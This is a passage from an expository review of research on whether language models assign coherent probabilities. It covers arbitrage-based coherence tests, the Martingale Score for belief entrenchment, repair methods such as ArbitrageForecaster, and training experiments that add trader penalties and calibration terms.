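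Potash's problems have exact answers, so he could also compare coherence with accuracy. For every model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had at least twice the average error of those with a gap below 0.1. This is partly arithmetic, because if two numbers that should be equal are far apart, at least one must be wrong, though the gap doesn't show which. When the gap was large, the sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

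### Stated numbers and beliefs

Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs. A model might give an event a 70% probability but choose a plan as if the event were unlikely, and a test that only collects stated probabilities would not detect this. Conversely, a model with coherent internal estimates could give incoherent answers because it translates those estimates poorly into numbers, as in Zhu and Griffiths' explanation.

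A language model assigns probabilities to the next word or part of a word. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that degrees of belief apply to whole propositions, so researchers have to connect the two before they can test the model for coherence. One way is to ask a yes-or-no question and use the probability that the model gives to "yes" as the next word.

Dragonevskiy measured this probability in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Answers to questions in the same format were close to coherent, but a bettor could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by exploiting inconsistencies across formats or between a claim and its negation. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter model on factual questions where its answers were uncertain.

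Dragonevskiy also proves that perfect text prediction can cause such conflicts. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first writes 80% of his text in a formal style, and the second writes 80% of hers in a casual style. A perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a casual one. A bettor who sells half a share at 0.8 and buys half a share at 0.2 gains 0.3 whether or not the claim is true.

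Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor makes no mistake, since style is evidence about who is writing, but argues that a user's choice of style is no evidence about the claim itself. More text of the same kind wouldn't remove the conflict, because the training never compares answers to the same question in different styles. The proof covers only training on text prediction, but developers usually train chat models further.

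Internal probabilities can also look coherent just because the model is nearly certain of its answers, which then pass the negation check even when they are wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model was nearly certain in most of the cases where it showed almost no measurable incoherence.

### Predictable changes of mind

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's estimates for the same question at different points in its reasoning, whereas the earlier tests compare answers to different questions. A coherent reasoner who expects her estimate to rise after more thought should raise it now, so her present estimate shouldn't predict the direction of her next revision. A logical inductor's prices satisfy a similar condition in the long run.

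To test this, the researchers fit a straight line to many revisions:

$$\text{later estimate}-\text{earlier estimate}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times\text{earlier estimate}+\text{error}.$$

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise relative to low ones. With a slope of 0.1, an estimate that starts at 90% moves up by 8 percentage points more, on average, than one that starts at 10%. He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment.

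The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

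These estimates came from GPT-4o, not from the models themselves. It read each step of the reasoning and rated how strongly that step supported the claim. Two people who rated small samples mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. However, the score could partly measure how firmly a model words its conclusions. A cautious opening followed by a confident summary would count as entrenchment, even if only the tone had changed.

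A predictable revision can also be an improvement. Suppose a forecaster is too cautious at first and assigns 60% to events that happen 80% of the time and 40% to events that happen 20% of the time. If further thought moves her estimates to 80% and 20%, they become more accurate, yet her Martingale Score is 2. The score shows that either her earlier or her later estimates are flawed, but it doesn't show which ones.

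The evidence suggests that the models' revisions to their forecasts were usually not improvements of this kind. Combinations with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. This doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors, since a weaker model may both reason and forecast poorly. However, the relationship remained when the researchers controlled for the choice of model. They could not show the same relationship for decisions about papers.

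### Mathematical statements

All these tests concern events in the world or calculations from stated evidence. There appears to be no published test of whether language models assign coherent probabilities to related mathematical statements that they haven't yet proved or refuted.

The closest study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), concerns a model's estimates of its own success. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability of success for each and then tried to prove or refute them. The researchers excluded eight problems that already had solutions and five that were faulty or unclear.

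The model's probabilities for the other 87 problems averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Still, the probabilities carried some information. The model settled three of the eight problems it gave a probability between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 it gave less than 60%. It gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

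The model probably looked more overconfident than it would have on a random selection of problems, because it listed only conjectures it predicted it would settle. Choosing problems this way favours those whose difficulty it had underestimated. Some of the problems also shared a method of proof, so the nine successes were not independent.

The study tests calibration, not coherence, because the model gave only one probability for each problem. A test of coherence could also ask for the probability that each conjecture is true, which must be at least as high as the probability that the model will prove it. Savage's example would make a simpler test. A researcher could ask a model without access to a computer for the probability that a particular remote digit of pi is 0, then 1, and so on up to 9, using a separate session for each value. The ten answers should add up to 100%, and if the model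 has no way to predict the digit, each should be close to 10%.

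## Making language-model probabilities coherent

If a model gives both A and "not A" a probability of 0.6, its squared errors are 0.16 for the true statement and 0.36 for the false one, a total of 0.52. Switching to the nearest coherent probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5, lowers the total to 0.50 whether A is true or false.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007; journal version 2009) proves that incoherent forecasts can always be replaced with coherent ones that have a better total score in every possible world. If the forecasts are already coherent, no others do at least as well in every world.

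The theorem covers the Brier score and every other continuous proper scoring rule. Under a proper rule, a forecaster expects the best score when she states the probability she believes. If she believes 0.6, she expects a squared error of 0.24 by saying 0.6 and 0.2425 by saying 0.65. Absolute error isn't a proper rule, because she would expect an error of 0.48 by saying 0.6 but a lower error, 0.47, by saying 0.65.

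For the Brier score, the proof is geometric. A list of n probabilities is a point in n-dimensional space, and so is each possible world, with a 1 for every true statement and a 0 for every false one. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the worlds, so they form a solid without dents. The repair moves the incoherent forecasts to the nearest point of this solid, a distance d away. At that point, the lines to the old forecasts and to any world form an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards that world would lead closer to the old forecasts. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the old forecasts to the world is at least d² plus the squared distance from the new forecasts to the world. The squared distance from forecasts to a world is their total squared error in that world, so the repair lowers the total by at least d².

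In the example, both probabilities move by 0.1, so d² is 0.02, and the gain is exactly d². In other cases, the gain depends on which events are true. Predd and colleagues consider a forecaster who gives E a probability of 0.95 and F 0.55, although E implies F. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.75 for both. Moving to these forecasts reduces the total error by 0.48 if only F is true, and by 0.08 if both are true or both are false.

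In at least one world the gain is exactly d², which is very small when the forecasts are already close to coherent. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests with 14 stock events, the average arbitrage profit against GPT-OSS-120B was about 0.0021. For a set of answers with this profit, some coherent set differs from it by at most 0.0021 per answer, so the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score is at most 0.0000044, compared with the models' Brier scores of about 0.2. With a profit of 0.199, the highest average in the tests, the guaranteed improvement would be between about 0.003 and 0.04, depending on how many answers have to change.

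Finding the nearest coherent forecasts can take too long when there are many statements. Dragonevskiy points out that the same proof works for partial repairs. Locally coherent forecasts also form a convex set that contains every world, so moving to the nearest of them also lowers the total error in every world.

### Repairing one answer at a time

The theorem guarantees a lower total squared error, but someone who asks only about A doesn't benefit from a better answer about "not A". If A is true, moving its probability from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the squared error of that answer from 0.16 to 0.25.

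Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to make this kind of repair. Given a question, it uses a language model to write logically related questions and gets a probability for each from the underlying forecaster. It then treats these probabilities as prices and calculates the consistent values that a bettor would move them to if she maximized her guaranteed profit. It returns only the new probability for the original question, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that this probability is more accurate than the old one.

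ArbitrageForecaster doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose a forecaster answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When asked the original question, ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two answers into about 0.55. When asked the first paraphrase, it combines the second and third into about 0.65, so the two combined answers still differ by about 0.1.

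Repeating the repair can help. Paleka and colleagues prove that the remaining violations shrink to zero if the related questions are always the same for a given question and every answer settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1. However, one round with all ten of their checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies that number by 49. They estimated that a single question would cost about 2 cents with one round on GPT-4o-mini and about 2,500 dollars with four.

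They therefore tested only a few versions, using GPT-4o-mini as the forecaster. The table shows results on questions from news articles after four rounds of repair. The "total probability" version compares P(A) with the value calculated from P(B), P(A | B) and P(A | not B), using a new B each time. The rows for the checks give the average guaranteed profit, so lower is better in every row.

| | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Total probability |
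|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation check | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase check | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Total probability check | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Conjunction check | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Conditional check | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
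| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each repair worked on the checks it targeted, but the negation repair more than doubled the violations of the conditional check and made those of the conjunction check almost six times as large. It changes the answers to A and to "A and B" separately, so it can break the relation between them. The negation repair also made the forecasts less accurate, and most of that loss of accuracy came in the first round.

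The total probability repair lowered the average violation on all ten checks and improved the Brier score, perhaps because it makes the forecaster consider other relevant events. But 87% of the repaired answers still failed the conditional check. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the repairs don't reliably improve accuracy, or make forecasts more consistent on checks they don't target.

Dragonevskiy tested a simpler repair on 412 claims about real facts, arranged in pairs. Each pair was either a claim and its negation or two phrasings of one claim. Moving each pair to the nearest coherent probabilities raised the share of correct answers from 52.7% to 61.2% for the negation pairs, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% for the phrasing pairs. The theorem concerns squared errors, so this drop doesn't contradict it. Suppose a model gives two phrasings of a true claim probabilities of 0.7 and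 0.1. The first answer is correct because it is above 0.5. The repair changes both probabilities to 0.4, which makes both answers wrong but reduces the total squared error from 0.90 to 0.72.

Other researchers have proposed repairs for the same weakness. *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) showed that a bettor can exploit both the probabilities and the preferences of language models. A money pump is a series of trades that drains value from someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper correct the model's outputs after it produces them. Andrews and Sarkar also list *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) among the proposed repairs.

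### Penalties that need no answers

Training could make a model's first answer more coherent, which would avoid the extra queries. Betz and Richardson showed in 2023 that language models trained on synthetic text became more coherent through self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Andrews also cites a 2026 study in which Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a Bayesian program's predictions, and the gains carried over to new tasks.

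Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty during training. A program lists a set of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as the combinations of rain and no rain in Boston and New York, and builds events from them. The way the events are built determines how they are related, so the program can calculate the profit from the model's answers without data on whether it rained. The calculation takes time polynomial in the number of events and outcomes, although the number of outcomes can double with each additional city.

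The profit is zero only when the answers are coherent, so the penalty covers every relation among the chosen events. Andrews suggests describing the same events in several ways and counting differences between the answers as violations. A second model could search for events on which the first model's answers are likely to be incoherent.

Andrews and Sarkar see another reason to expect such training to work. GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it received all 14 stock questions together, so a model might learn to think through related events before answering a single question. They also note that the profit is an exact reward for a whole set of answers, so it may be less noisy than a reward estimated by a trained model.

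Andrews reports no training experiments and warns that the penalty can't be the only objective, because a coherent model's beliefs can be arbitrary. A model could reduce the penalty to zero on many checks by answering 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues raise the same concern about training on their checks. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) suggests a measure for probes, which are simple formulas that read a probability from a model's internal activity. The measure also rewards more decisive beliefs, which discourages a probe from answering 50% to everything but doesn't prevent it from being consistently certain of falsehoods.

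### Traders who combine a few claims

Dragonevskiy tried such a penalty in a single-author preprint from September 2026 that has no outside reviewers. The experiments use small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Andrews's penalty covers every relation in a set of events, while Dragonevskiy limits the number of related claims that a trader can combine. Logical induction instead limits its traders' computing time.

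A trader at level 2 can bet on a claim and its negation, or on two phrasings of the same claim. At level 3, a trader can also combine three claims linked by a rule of inference. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "mountain A is higher than B", 0.9 to "B is higher than C", and 0.5 to "A is higher than C". Any two of these answers are compatible. But the first two claims imply the third, so its probability should be at least 0.8. A trader who sells a third of a share in each of the first two claims and buys a third of a share in the last makes a profit of at least 0.1.

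The largest possible profit never falls from one level to the next. Each level corresponds to a form of local coherence, and full coherence requires that even traders who can combine all the claims can't profit. Dragonevskiy goes further and defines a model's understanding of a set of words as the highest level at which traders can't profit from its answers, but accepts that this definition leaves out any connection between the words and the world.

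The levels also imply that a model trained against traders at one level should become more coherent on new claims at that level, but not on patterns that belong to the next level.

The trader's bets on different phrasings come from Dragonevskiy's argument about two authors who disagree and prefer different styles. A perfect predictor of their texts answers differently depending on the style. If each author writes a fraction s of their text in their own preferred style and the rest in the other's, its answers in the two styles differ by 2s − 1, which is zero only if style gives no information about the author.

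Within either style, the predictor's answers are coherent because they are a mixture of two coherent sets of beliefs, so a test that uses only one style will not reveal any incoherence. A model that imitates such texts perfectly must give different answers in the two styles, so Dragonevskiy adds a penalty for differences between phrasings. The penalty applies only to phrasings that the developer has declared to mean the same thing.

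Dragonevskiy had planned to stop the project before any training if the median profit against every model was below 0.05. All four medians were below that threshold, and the highest was 0.024. But these medians pooled several kinds of claims within a single format, so they did not measure the larger inconsistencies between formats. Dragonevskiy therefore continued, writing down new criteria before each experiment. The criteria were not filed with an outside registry, so only the project's own records show when they were written.

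### Half the runs collapse

The first training experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Four control runs trained the model to answer factual questions correctly. Four other runs used the same training but added a penalty equal to the profit of the best level-2 trader. For example, if the model assigns probability p to a claim and p′ to its negation, this profit is |p + p′ − 1|/2.

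On new claims, the median profit from negations was 0.331 in the control runs and 0.003 in the penalized runs. But the penalized runs answered 78.9% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 86.2% for the controls. On questions that required chaining two comparisons, the penalized runs averaged 70.4% and the controls averaged 95.0%.

The four penalized runs differed in ways the averages don't show. In two of them, the model became coherent but lost accuracy, and its answers to the chained questions were no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found that this collapse took two forms. The model either gave every claim a probability of about 50% or gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the facts. In at least one of the other two runs, the model became far more coherent and stayed about as accurate as the controls.

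The next experiment added a calibration term. The model now minimized

$$\text{error on factual questions}+\lambda\times\text{trader's profit}+\mu\times(p-t)^2$$

where p is its probability for a claim with a known answer, and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Dragonevskiy set λ to 0.3 and μ to 0.5, and left out the last term for claims about invented things, where 50% is a sensible answer. A later experiment removed the trader but kept the calibration term. The table gives averages over the training runs, and a dash marks results that Dragonevskiy doesn't give.

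| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and calibration | Facts, calibration and trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit from two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| New facts answered correctly | 55.3% | 83.2% | – | 84.8% |
| Chained questions answered correctly | 73.0% | 94.0% | – | 91.4% |

The calibration term reduced the negation errors by itself, because it also trains the model on the negated claims. It didn't reduce the differences between formats, so the reduction in those differences came from the trader. Eight of the ten runs with the full objective met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability, one missed it narrowly, and one clearly deteriorated.

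It is less certain that the calibration term prevented the collapse. The new experiment also saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and kept the copy with the best combination of accuracy and coherence on a separate set of claims. This selection could have rejected some collapsing models even without the new term. The main runs also used a weaker trader penalty than before, although four runs at the original strength didn't collapse either.

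The prediction about levels was only partly right. In the first experiment, training against level-2 traders didn't improve the model's answers about conjunctions, which belong to level 3. But in all ten runs with the full objective, the model became more coherent on chains of comparisons, which also belong to level 3. Dragonevskiy suggests that how far the benefit spreads depends on the words in the training claims rather than on the type of inference.

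Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment with Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different developer. The average profit from differences between formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061. The median profit from negations fell almost to zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076, so the model's probabilities must still have been badly inconsistent on some claims. Medians can therefore overstate the improvement, and this caution also applies to the large fall in the table. The training did carry over to a new way of phrasing negations, where the median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the controls.

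In another experiment, a small neural network replaced the exact calculation of the best trade. It divided its bets among four real opportunities and four decoys without being told which were which. The share it put on real opportunities rose from about 50% to 75%, and the model it helped to train became about as coherent as with the exact calculation. This is a step towards the adversary that Andrews and Paleka et al. suggest, but the network only chose from a prepared list and didn't have to find contradictions in ordinary text.

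### Certainty that passes for coherence

The method was less stable at 7 billion parameters. With the same settings, the median profit from negations fell to zero, but in one of four runs the model collapsed and answered only 51.3% of new factual questions correctly. No collapse occurred in four further runs with a weaker trader penalty or a stronger calibration term, but four runs are too few to show that these changes reliably prevent it.

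Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already looked coherent, partly because it gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0% or 100%. Dragonevskiy measures certainty on a scale from 0, for a probability of 50%, to 1, for a probability of 0% or 100%. The model scored close to 1 on almost every type of claim. Its tenth-percentile scores were between 0.70 and 0.94, and a score of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 5% or 95%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

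When a model this certain contradicts itself, it does so almost completely. A trader makes the maximum profit, 0.5, when the model is certain of both a claim and its negation. The median profit against the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.43 for claims about the heights of mountains and 0.48 for claims about the lengths of rivers.

Not all larger models behave this way. SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from another developer, was much more confident about claims involving real things than about claims involving invented ones, whose answers it could not have learned. Comparing the two kinds of claims can therefore help distinguish knowledge from mere confidence, which the arbitrage profit can't do.

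### Whether accuracy follows

Repairing incoherent probabilities is guaranteed to improve accuracy only when the repair moves the whole set of answers to the nearest coherent set and the score counts every answer. ArbitrageForecaster returns one answer at a time, and its Brier score improved with some repairs and worsened with others. Training with a trader alone made accuracy worse on average.

With the calibration term, Dragonevskiy's model was 1.6 percentage points more accurate on new factual questions than the controls, a difference that random variation between runs could easily produce. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to more than 80% because of training on facts, which the controls also received. Dragonevskiy therefore claims that coherence did not measurably reduce accuracy, and accepts that a system that consistently believed the Earth was flat would pass every coherence check.

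Training for accuracy, on the other hand, can make a model more coherent. Andrews cites *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), in which Chandak, Goel and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts of real events. The trained model violated Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks less, even though the training didn't target consistency. This method needs questions whose answers are already known, a requirement that Andrews's penalty was designed to avoid.
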